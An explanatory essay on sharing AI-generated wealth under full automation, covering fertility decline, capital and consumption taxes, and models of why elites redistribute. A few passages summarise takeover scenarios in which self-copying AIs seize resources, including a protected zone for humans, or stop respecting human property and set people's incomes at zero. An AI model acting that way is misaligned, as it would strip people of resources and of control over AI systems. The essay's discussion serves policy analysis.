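# Sharing the gains from AI when human work is no longer needed: whether transfers would last and whether people would keep having children

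## The question, the argument and the terms

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. No economy has reached it. If one did, employers would have little reason to pay for human work, and most people would have to live on payments or services from the state, or on a share in the machines. Much of the writing on the subject is about how to divide the gains. It leaves open whether those who control the machines would keep supporting people they no longer need as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and whether people living in such comfort would keep having children.

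The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, explained why displaced workers could not all make a living by serving one another. People who sell services depend on customers who earn money in industries such as farming and manufacturing. When robots take those jobs, service providers lose their customers and run short of money, while it accumulates in the industries. In the extreme case, which Moravec called ridiculous, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that no one can afford. Shareholders avoid the problem because they collect dividends without working, but everyone else needs transfers or shares of their own.

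A transfer is income or services that people receive without giving work in return, such as a state pension or free schooling. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions, would be a transfer. Universal basic capital would instead give each person assets that produce income, often with limits on selling them. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. Under full automation, the labour share could fall close to zero while total income grew.

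Leverage is the ability to make others worse off by withholding something they need. Workers have it when they can strike, and taxpayers have it when the state depends on their money. Soldiers have it when a ruler needs an army, so the ruler has to keep them reasonably content. Voters have it as long as elections decide who governs.

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at the current birth rates for each age. Because it uses a single year's births, it dips when women postpone having children, even if they have just as many in the end. Completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, avoids that distortion but takes decades to observe. Replacement level is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. The economics writer Noah Smith (2025), in *The dawn of the posthuman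 age*, puts it at about 2.1 in rich countries and 2.3 in poor ones, where more children die before adulthood. Dividing the total fertility rate by replacement level gives the rough size of each generation compared with the one before. At 1.4 children per woman in a rich country, each generation is about two thirds the size of the last.

### The comfort objection

The comfort objection is the claim that people provided for by machines may accept comfort in place of power and then have too few children to replace themselves. It runs as follows:

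1. Human work loses nearly all its market value.
2. Whoever controls the machines keeps people comfortable.
3. People accept comfort and lose the power to demand more.
4. Comfortable people with machine entertainment and machine companions have fewer than about 2.1 children per woman.
5. Nothing reverses this.
6. The population dwindles to nothing.

Step 2 is what advocates of redistribution hope for. People who debate how to share the gains usually count a secure income for everyone as success, and the comfort objection assumes that this has been achieved. A more generous payment therefore does not answer the objection unless it also changes how many children people have or how much power they keep.

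The last step follows from the two before it by arithmetic. A population whose fertility stays below replacement forever shrinks towards zero, whether the rate is 2.0 children per woman or 1.0. The decline is faster at 1.0, where each generation is about half the size of the one before, than at 2.0, where it is about a twentieth smaller. Step 5, that nothing reverses the decline, needs the most support because it is a claim about every community and every later generation. It would be false if even one group stayed above replacement and kept its children in the group.

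The loss of power in step 3 matters because it would limit what people could do later. Without leverage, they would find it hard to reverse the decline in births if they came to regret it, and hard to defend their payments if the controllers of the machines reconsidered making them. Births can fall without any loss of power, since voters in full control of their government may still want few children. Serfs, who had almost no political power, had many. Step 3 also combines two causes. People may stop bothering with politics because they are content, or they may lose their leverage because no one needs their work, however discontented they are. Persuasion might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

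### Four ways the arrangement could fail

Falling births are one of four separate ways universal support could break down, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

Payments may stop. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, points out that lords and slaveholders, however brutal, depended on the people they exploited, so they had to leave them enough to live on and raise children. Workers whom machines have fully replaced lack even that protection, and their income depends on law, votes and goodwill. Woodhouse draws on the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in many small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI.

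Payments may instead continue but shrink relative to the economy. Suppose transfers begin at 20% of output and keep the same purchasing power while output doubles every ten years. After fifty years they amount to about 0.6% of output. Recipients can buy as much food as before, but they can no longer compete with richer buyers for land or anything else in fixed supply, and richer people can outspend them on lawyers, lobbying or defence.

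The forum essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes where that danger could lead even under fairly favorable conditions. It assumes that the AIs are fairly well disposed, that Earth is a protected zone, and that something like property rights survives, although the AIs trade through a system too fast and complex for ordinary people to join. The writer still guesses, with great uncertainty, that most biological humans would die, or die out, some 10 to 80 years later. Among AIs that copy themselves, those that seize the most resources leave the most successors, and eventually they have a reason to want the protected zone too. The argument requires that no coalition be strong enough to enforce the protection, and the essay allows that AIs which foresaw the danger might well form one in time.

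In another case, payments continue in full but too few children are born to maintain the population. This is the comfort objection proper. If a fund pays out a fixed total each year, each person's payment grows as the population falls, so the accounts would look excellent and show no sign of the problem.

Finally, the number of claimants may grow faster than the fund. If the number of claimants grows by 3% a year and the total payout by 2%, each person's payment halves in about seventy years. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* notes that through most of history any surplus tended to lead to a larger population, and that the past few centuries are unusual because wealth has grown faster than population. Some religious communities, such as the Hutterites, still aim for large families. Digital minds would make the problem far worse if the law ever gave them a claim on the fund, because copying one takes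 much less time than raising a child.

A collapse in births could eventually lead to a surplus of claimants. If most people had few children and a small minority had many, the majority would shrink while the minority grew to replace it. The minority's descendants might in time claim more than the fund could pay.

### Where the objection comes from

Several writers made parts of this argument over about a century, usually without the rest of it. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek included a surprising amount of it in *R.U.R.*, staged in 1921. The play is about a factory that mass-produces artificial workers called robots. In one scene Helena, the wife of the factory's director, reads in a newspaper that another week has passed without a recorded birth, and asks the men around her why.

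Alquist, the factory's builder, replies that the world has become a paradise in which no one has to work, suffer or do anything except enjoy himself. Dr Gall, who designs the robots, first admits that no one understands it, then suggests that "mankind is actually no longer needed". Whether the cause is comfort, as Alquist says, or uselessness, as Gall suggests, matters for policy. Any successful system of transfers would preserve the comfort, but people might still find ways to be useful to one another outside the market. Gall also says that nothing reverses the decline because the robots make life so much easier that anyone who tried to halt production would be lynched.

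The play can be read in other ways. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, treats the cause of the childlessness as unknown. The robots also rise up and kill Čapek's humans before they can die out in comfort. The play shows that the worry is older than television, the contraceptive pill and the electronic computer, but it is not evidence about real birth rates.

Moravec's version included the comfort but not the childlessness. He proposed taxing robot industries to fund pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth" until most of the population lived on those pensions. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, he repeated the idea in *Wired* in 1995, as a corporate tax that would fund lifetime social security for everyone. He also credited James Albus, a US government automation researcher, with an alternative from the early 1980s,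 which was to give all citizens stock in trusts that own automated industries.

Moravec was more hopeful about power than the comfort objection suggests. He expected people to keep the vote, one of their very few remaining advantages, and to use it chiefly to protect their benefits. But he also expected companies to understand human psychology so well that they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters whom companies can steer this way are a weak safeguard, and he did not resolve that tension. He predicted no decline in births. He thought humanity's long past as hunter-gatherers, with free time for children and socializing, had prepared people well for life without jobs.

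The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed a mechanism for the decline in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006). The paradox is that no one has detected a space-faring species, though the galaxy seems to have had ample time to produce them. Miller argued that evolved minds pursue cues that once went along with survival and reproduction, such as tasty food and attractive mates, rather than pursuing descendants directly. Technology can imitate those cues, and it improves faster than minds evolve to resist the imitations. Miller suggested that most intelligent species therefore "go extinct gradually" as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

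This is speculation, supported by examples from consumer life but not by any measured effect on births. Miller also noted that personality varies and that some of the variation is heritable, so lineages with more self-control and a dislike of virtual entertainment would persist. If he is right, step 5 fails and humanity survives as their descendants. In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, Art Keller records a different concern of Miller's, that mass unemployment caused by AI would destroy self-esteem, meaning, and sexual and social attraction. In that case, misery would damage relationships, and higher payments alone might not repair them.

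The essay *A gentle apocalypse*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, comes closest to the full argument. In its scenario, an AI economy becomes self-sufficient and meets everyone's basic needs without human work. People might still need one another for friendship, sex and art, but games and AI companions adapt to each person until other humans, who have needs of their own, become tiresome. Having "real babies" then feels about as urgent as a New Year's resolution to eat better. A few communities limit their use of AI, while elsewhere people "peacefully and happily die off". The writer is not much troubled by this and regards the AI as a kind of child that carries on human values.

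One commenter objected that many people will go on wanting children whatever happens to factory work, and that robots that can change nappies might make parenthood more attractive. The commenter also asked why powerful AIs would provide such a utopia. Another difficulty is that the essay never explains why the descendants of the communities that limit AI would not repopulate the world.

Smith drew a similar picture from current birth statistics on his blog Noahpinion in June 2025. He describes a second fall in fertility, from low to very low, driven by people who never form couples or never have children. He suspects that the cause is phones and social media replacing offline relationships, but concedes that the evidence is mostly correlation and timing. His explanation doesn't involve automation of work or transfers. He partly supports step 5, since he doubts that paying parents or encouraging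 cultural change will restore births.

He is alarmed mainly for economic reasons: there would be too few young workers to support the old and too few researchers to produce new ideas. Full automation would remove both problems. It would also remove much of the pressure on governments to raise birth rates, so a society that no longer needs workers might let its population shrink with less protest.

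### The labour market in late 2026

Step 1 is a projection and does not describe any present economy, though AI systems now do a great deal of skilled work. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, and that length has grown rapidly.

Unemployment in the United States has nonetheless fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives a rate of 4.0% for November, against 4.5% a year earlier. Part of the fall came from a shrinking labour force, which lost about a million people over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Rainey also reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. If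 machines were pushing people out, though, we would expect more people outside the labour force to want work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.5 million such people in November, 547,000 fewer than the month before. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who sees a shortage of available workers, the opposite of what step 1 predicts.

Pay gives the premise slightly more support. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's work bought a little less. Employee pay and benefits have also fallen as a share of US gross domestic income since about 1970, but they still make up roughly half of it. That figure excludes self-employed earnings, so the full labour share is somewhat higher, far above the near-zero level that step 1 implies.

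The economist Tyler Cowen, in his talk on human life in a post-AGI world, doubts that step 1 will come true even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. He expects that many jobs will still need humans and that total leisure will rise without mass unemployment, though he says AI has so far made him work harder. If Cowen is right, most people will not depend on transfers, and the question of who keeps paying for them matters much less. Births might still fall, because more free time and better machine entertainment could draw people away from family life even while they have jobs.

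## Economic models: could the gains pay for everyone?

For about two centuries, wages have risen as machines have multiplied. The usual explanation is that workers became scarce relative to machines. A carpenter gains little from a third hammer, and similarly, when owners keep adding equipment while the number of workers barely changes, each new machine earns less than the one before. Firms compete to hire people to work with their machines, so wages rise as the return on capital falls.

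Economists call two inputs gross complements if accumulating one lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes if accumulating it raises that share. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares capital that complements labour to water in a desert. An oasis owner who digs another oasis earns more. But if every owner digs until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the supply grows, so the owners' combined income drops and everyone who drinks gains. Workers have so far gained from the accumulation of capital in the same way. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily replace labour, at least in the United States.

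This correction fails once machines can also do the worker's part. A new hammer no longer needs a free worker, because a robot can swing it. Returns on capital then do not fall as machines multiply, and firms have no reason to bid up wages. Owners' income grows with the number of machines while workers' income does not, so the labour share shrinks. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell notes that every standard model of automation has this result if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners collect more income than workers do, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

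### Which owners gain

"Capital" covers both robots and the software that runs them, and the difference matters for deciding what to tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate the two in a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from given inputs:

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

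Y is total output. K is physical capital, including buildings, equipment, robots and computer chips. S is all the cognitive work that directs this hardware, and it combines the work of humans (H) and AI software (AI). The weights α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how much hardware counts relative to cognitive work and how much people count relative to AI.

The exponent θ describes how easily hardware and cognitive work replace each other. It is negative, meaning the two are gross complements, because instructions are useless without a machine to carry them out. The exponent ω describes how easily people and AI replace each other. When ω is negative, AI is a tool that needs a human user, and when ω is between 0 and 1, AI can do every essential task alone.

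If each input earns roughly what it contributes, hardware's share of income is α(K/Y)^θ and the human share is (1 − α)β(S/Y)^θ(H/S)^ω. As AI grows, H/S falls towards zero, and because ω is positive, the human share falls too. Growiec and colleagues find that the income workers lose goes to the owners of hardware rather than the owners of AI software, because software spreads easily to all the hardware available and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Hardware's share of income rises towards one, while the shares of human work and AI software both fall towards zero.

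In a simple example with θ = −1, ω = 1 and both weights at one half, the economy starts with one unit each of hardware, human work and AI. Half of all income goes to hardware, and a quarter each to people and AI. If AI then grows seventeenfold while nothing else changes, output rises by only 80% and wages fall by 96%. Hardware's share of income rises to 90%, while AI software's falls to about 9% and people's to about half of one per cent. If hardware also grows ninefold, in line with total cognitive work, wages return to their starting level, but the human share is still below 3%. The labour share falls sharply in both cases, but the wage depends on how fast hardware grows.

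The example also shows that hardware owners end up with all the income only if cognitive work grows faster than hardware. But Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. In that case, the formula would hold hardware's share constant below one, and software owners would keep a sizeable share. The predicted fall in the human share is more secure, but it requires AI to do all the essential tasks. If even a fraction of them still need people, workers move into those tasks and become scarce again, and the labour share settles well above zero.

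Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes Jones's argument that the capital share could go to zero instead. If machines in effect replicate human workers for free, he reasons, capital might become so abundant that it is "unpriced like air". He offers this as a thought experiment to unsettle confident forecasts. This outcome would be excellent for people without capital, but it requires that nothing people can own stays scarce, and land would still be scarce.

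### Inequality and the case for a capital tax

A high capital share would matter little if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

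They expect worse, because the assets that would gain most from automation are company shares, for which the coefficient is well over 0.9. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held public stock, and the poorer half own 1%. About half of the poorer half's assets are housing, and ordinary houses aren't used to make robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

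Ownership would then become more concentrated if richer people saved more of their income or earned higher returns, and at present they do both. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot, and such companies' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Wages give people without capital a way to acquire some, but without them, children's wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its capital could not earn it back, and a family with many children would have to divide it. Poor countries would also lose their way of catching up with rich ones, which has been to equip low-wage workers with imported machines.

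Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. The French economist Thomas Piketty proposed such a tax in 2013. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong that accumulation by the rich had always widened inequality, but that it would do so under full automation. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise build their next factory in a country with lower taxes. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country would need around a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one if capital earns 5% a year, but no more than a year if it earns 100%.

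Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that the labour share approaches zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps growing forever. For capital to keep growing, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Fast progress raises the required return by making machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, new machines must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Albrecht thinks the capital share could plausibly reach 70% or 80% and stop there.

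He objects to the tax because savers would respond by investing less. If they insist on 4% after tax and the government takes half of all returns, machines must earn 8% before tax. People then build fewer machines, until they are scarce enough to earn that much, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because savers could still spend their money instead of moving it abroad. Giving workers the revenue would not fully compensate them in the long run. They can receive only the output that remains after savers get their 4% and owners replace worn-out machines, and that remainder is largest with no capital tax.

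The argument depends heavily on the assumption that savers will hold any amount of capital at one fixed return and none below it. In *A Simpler Theory of Optimal Capital Taxation*, Saez and Stantcheva (2016) model people who value wealth for its own sake. Capital in their model responds to taxes only by a limited amount, so owners bear part of the tax. Albrecht's objection also weakens as wages disappear, since people who earn nothing cannot lose pay, though they still lose growth. Trammell and Patel accept that loss and expect it to be larger than it would be today, because growth in a fully automated economy depends on saving.

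### Would people still pay for human work?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that human work will lose its value. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and people moved into jobs that no one had imagined. Even if robots can do everything, Thompson expects people to want art, companionship and podcasts from other people because humans provide them. He also asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they satisfy every material desire.

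Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call such work "nostalgic jobs", in which customers pay for a human even though a machine would be cheaper and better. These jobs could survive, but to sustain the labour share they would have to take a substantial and lasting part of everyone's spending as machine-made goods became plentiful. Trammell and Patel's argument therefore allows some human performers to keep their audiences. It requires only that buyers find the machine-made alternative close enough not to shift most of their money to the human version. Customers would also need an income, as Moravec pointed out about service workers, and under full automation that income would come from capital or transfers.

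### Wages too low to live on

Korinek and Juelfs say that labour becomes economically redundant when the machines that replace a worker cost less than keeping a person alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how that could happen even in a growing economy. His argument uses another production function:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, with a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land, which stands for any essential input that investment cannot increase, such as energy. AI that can replace any worker adds to L. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which here is a·Y/L.

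If c is 0.1, doubling both labour and capital while land stays fixed raises output by a factor of only 1.87, so the wage falls by about 7%. After ten doublings, the wage has halved. Better technology can more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it might for many years after AI can replace workers. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

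Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a floor on wages, because when workers starved, labor became scarcer and wages rose. AI removes that floor, because if an AI does the same work with less energy, the wage can fall to the AI's running cost, whatever food costs. Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though these figures do not come from the model. The 20-year estimate depends less on land than on AI multiplying faster than factories and railways, as in the example where AI grew seventeenfold and hardware did not grow.

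Barnett also responds to the common objection that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less to produce it than its trading partner would. Both parties can gain by specialising this way, even if one is better at producing everything. People would therefore always have something to sell, but they might not earn enough from it to buy food. His forecast is only about wages, so people could still live well on dividends, public benefits or charity if someone pays them.

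### Which taxes would still raise money

Most rich countries fund their governments largely by taxing work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood ask what could replace those taxes, and their answer depends on the stage the economy has reached.

| Stage | Taxes on work | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
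| People do little paid work but still do most of the consuming | Negligible | Main source | Supporting |
| AI systems absorb most of what they produce | Negligible | Negligible | Main source |

A tax on work can raise at most a share s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when labour earns two thirds of income, 9.5% when it earns a tenth, and 1% when it earns a hundredth.

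Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption in a post-labour economy. A constant consumption tax takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later, so it does not discourage saving. It works like a one-off levy on existing fortunes, which the owners pay as they spend. They calculate that the United States could raise all its current tax revenue with a consumption tax of about 37.5%. In their simplest model without labour, ever higher rates would bring everyone close to equal consumption without slowing growth. In practice people would evade the tax or make more things at home, so Korinek and Lockwood leave some room for taxing capital. They would also tax rents, which are returns beyond what was needed to prompt an investment, such as income from unimproved land or monopoly.

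Albrecht notes that another economist, Basil Halperin, similarly argues against Trammell and Patel that a state could still tax consumption or land when labour earns nothing. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving. But it would leave capital in few hands. If the state could not commit to keeping the tax, rich people might also delay spending until rates fell. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the goal is to equalise living standards, which a consumption tax can do, or to spread economic power, which requires spreading ownership.

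Consumption taxes raise little revenue if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of this case, taxing more now leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. This is roughly 4% of the capital stock, not of profits, because the model counts surviving machines as part of each year's output. With different assumptions about how people value future consumption, and capital that grows 20% a year before tax, the rate rises to about 11%.

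Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI usage, often called a token tax after the units of text that AI models process, could reduce inequality at first. They find that its effect would fade in the long run because they expect AI software's share of income to shrink. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports AI and pays licence fees to a foreign owner. Corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss those fees, and foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. A levy on digital sales or on payments leaving the country does capture the fees. When the owners live in the country, annual wealth taxes reduce the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while income taxes that fund a basic income barely change it. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about saving and investment, but they show that some governments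 could be unable to tax the gains from AI even if the world were rich enough to support everyone.

### The cost of a basic living

Paying all 8.2 billion people $15,000 a year would cost about $123 trillion, roughly the whole of today's world output, leaving nothing for investment or public services. The same payments would take 12% of output in an economy producing $1,000 trillion, about eight times today's level, and 1.2% in one producing $10,000 trillion. World output would reach $1,000 trillion in about 70 years if it grew by 3% a year, and in about 22 years at 10%.

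These percentages hold only if $15,000 keeps its purchasing power. Robots would probably make manufactured goods cheaper, but land and energy could become more expensive as richer buyers competed for them. Suppose $1,500 of the payment is spent on land and energy, including what is built into rent and food prices, and that land and energy prices rise in proportion to output while other prices stay the same. To buy the same things, each person would need about $26,000 a year in the $1,000 trillion economy, and paying everyone that amount would take 21% of output. In the $10,000 trillion economy, each person would need about $135,000, which would take 11% of output, and the share would never fall below 10% however much output grew.

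In this case, a fixed payment of $15,000 would be far too small. In the largest economy, the land and energy alone would cost about $122,000 per person, eight times the payment. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying any basic income to total output or to capital income. More expensive land also produces more rent to tax. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, excluding urban land, earn about 5% of world income. They expect this share to stay low for a long time but to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. If everyone received an equal part of that rent, their income would rise along with the cost of living.

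### The cost of falling behind

Giving people capital instead of cash ties their income to growth, but their share of all capital can still shrink. If a group starts with 10% of all capital and its wealth grows by 4% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%, after a century the group is about fifty times richer but owns only about 4% of the total. After two centuries it owns about 1.6%.

The gap can be wider than one percentage point for people who have to live on their capital. A household with $500,000 that earns 5% and spends $15,000 a year adds 2% to its wealth. A billionaire who earns the same return and spends $5 million adds 4.5%. The household may remain comfortable, but it gradually loses influence over the companies whose shares it owns. Taxes on large fortunes could close the gap. So could a rule that makes their owners spend more, which Trammell and Patel also consider.

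### What the models assume about property and control

In these models, if output grows many times over and a government can tax it, supporting everyone at today's average income takes a modest share of output, unless land and energy become far more expensive. Korinek and Juelfs think redistribution should in principle be easy by then. Korinek and Lockwood, however, calculate what a planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally would choose. Their model doesn't cover the political question of why anyone with power would make the same choices.

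The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. One is that present property rights will survive. Thompson finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AIs will end up owning most capital, because rapid change keeps creating new kinds of assets and AIs will know which to buy before people do. The human share could then shrink legally, by the same arithmetic that reduces 10% to 4%.

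Growiec and colleagues consider a similar economy, in which AIs respect human property but accumulate their own capital faster than people do. Inequality among people might even fall while humanity's share of the world's wealth shrank toward zero. They also mention that AIs might stop respecting human property and set people's incomes as they please, perhaps at zero. Their analysis of taxes and transfers assumes this doesn't happen.

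## Models of politics: would those who control the machines keep paying?

Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why elites have often given up money and power to poorer people. Most depend on ordinary people having some form of leverage. Full automation would weaken each form in a different way.

### Fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taxes later rose from about 8% of British national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales, which had climbed to 0.63 by 1871, fell to 0.44 by 1901.

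In one model, a small elite holds power and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy, so the poor revolt only if they would end up with more than they have now. The elite pays the poor just enough to prevent a revolt, and pays nothing when there is no threat of one.

Suppose total income is 100 a year and the poor earn 20 of it. If a revolt destroys a fraction m of income and gives the poor the rest, the transfer needed to prevent it is (1 − m) × 100 − 20, or zero if that is negative. At m = 0.6, a revolt would give the poor 40, so the elite has to pay them 20. At m = 0.9, a revolt would give them 10, which is less than they already earn, so the elite can pay nothing.

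Automation affects both parts of this calculation. People without wages have less to lose, so at m = 0.9 the necessary transfer rises from zero to 10 if the poor earn nothing. But machines that police and fight for the elite make revolts more destructive and less likely to succeed. A revolt that has a one in fifty chance of success and destroys half the economy is worth 1% of income to the rebels on average, before counting the danger to their lives. A revolt certain to succeed at m = 0.99 is worth the same, and the elite can prevent either one by paying 1% of income.

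In a world economy producing $10,000 trillion a year, 1% would give each of today's 8.2 billion people about $12,000, roughly four fifths of present world output per person. They could live in some comfort despite having almost no leverage. But if better drones and surveillance raised m to 0.9999, the payment needed would fall to about $120 a year, although the economy would be just as rich. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research on an early version of this change, in which local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and the purchases reduce the unrest.

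How often revolt is possible also matters. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it is possible only in some years, and that the elite stops paying in the others. Suppose revolt is possible one year in ten, m is 0.6 in those years, and people value each year's income at 95% of the previous year's. A successful revolt would give the poor an extra 20 every year. The elite would have to hand over 138 in each year when revolt is possible to match that, which is more than the whole economy produces. If revolt were possible eight years in ten, about 25 would be enough.

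An elite facing a rare threat therefore has to offer something it cannot easily take back, such as the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under elite rule while Britain and France extended the vote. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize the two shared that year, likewise says that harmful institutions persist partly because binding promises are hard to make.

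*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal model of how capitalism survives its crises, applies the same reasoning. In the model, the elite redistributes just enough to prevent revolt, so revolutions never happen, but fear of them determines how much the elite pays. Promises made during a crisis lose credibility afterwards unless they become voting rights or constitutional social rights. If automation permanently ended the threat of revolt, the last crisis before then would be the last chance to win such rights, which would then have to survive without the fear that produced them.

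The first Acemoglu and Robinson model assumes that no one can take the vote away again. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), they let the elite mount coups. Coups are more tempting in unequal societies, because the poor majority votes for higher taxes there. Universal male suffrage took effect in Argentina in 1912, and coups ended democracy there in 1930, 1955 and 1976. The deterrent in this model is the income that everyone loses during the turmoil. Robots that kept working through a coup would remove much of that deterrent, while extreme inequality would increase what the elite gain from a coup.

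Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that spreading assets more equally, in a way that is hard to reverse, could make democracy safer because voters would then demand less redistribution. But an elite that expects the reform may mount a coup to prevent it, as they think happened in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. A plan to give everyone a share of the machines could carry the same risk if it came after the owners had stopped depending on workers.

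Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the fear of revolution contributed to democracy. Von Knebel (2026) reviews the explanations in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that this fear was the driving force, partly because heavily armed populations are not noticeably more likely to live in democracies. That is weak evidence, since the riots that alarmed British politicians did not depend on widespread gun ownership. But Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite contributed, especially to votes for women. The more these other causes mattered, the less automation threatens democracy, because a politician who needs votes to defeat a rival can still find them among people without jobs.

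### Votes in return for taxes

Governments that needed money for wars had to get it from their citizens, who demanded the vote in exchange. Citizens could bargain because the money came largely from their work. Under full automation, the state would need the agreement of the machines' owners instead.

Carvalho expects governments that lose income-tax revenue to strike a deal with AI companies, which would then have a say in what the government funds. He also describes how rich families could escape all taxes. A family that owns a car factory pays tax today on its profits and on much of what it buys. If it converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food and run its household, it no longer buys or sells anything that the state can tax. The state could still tax the family's land or robots, but only if it were strong enough to collect the money.

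*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Citizens would then not have to push for the tax when they have little bargaining power. Passing it early would not by itself stop a later government from repealing it.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Rulers may care more about the people who can remove them than about the population as a whole. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, call these people the winning coalition. In a dictatorship they may be a few generals and officials, and in a democracy they are roughly half the voters. A ruler who has $100 million for rewards can give 1,000 supporters $100,000 each, but 10 million supporters only $10 each. A ruler with a large coalition does better to spend the money on public goods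 such as clean water, which benefit everyone at once.

The ruler's budget has to satisfy this condition:

R + N·r·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

R is income that does not depend on people's willingness to work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is how much each one produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, g. On the spending side, p is the price of public goods, W is the size of the winning coalition, and z is the private reward to each member.

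Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt. A ruler who depends on taxes may respond to a threat by providing more of these goods, since cutting them would reduce revenue. A ruler with a large R can afford to suppress them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in their data that, under threat of revolution, governments with large oil or aid revenues tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while governments without such revenues tended to become more democratic.

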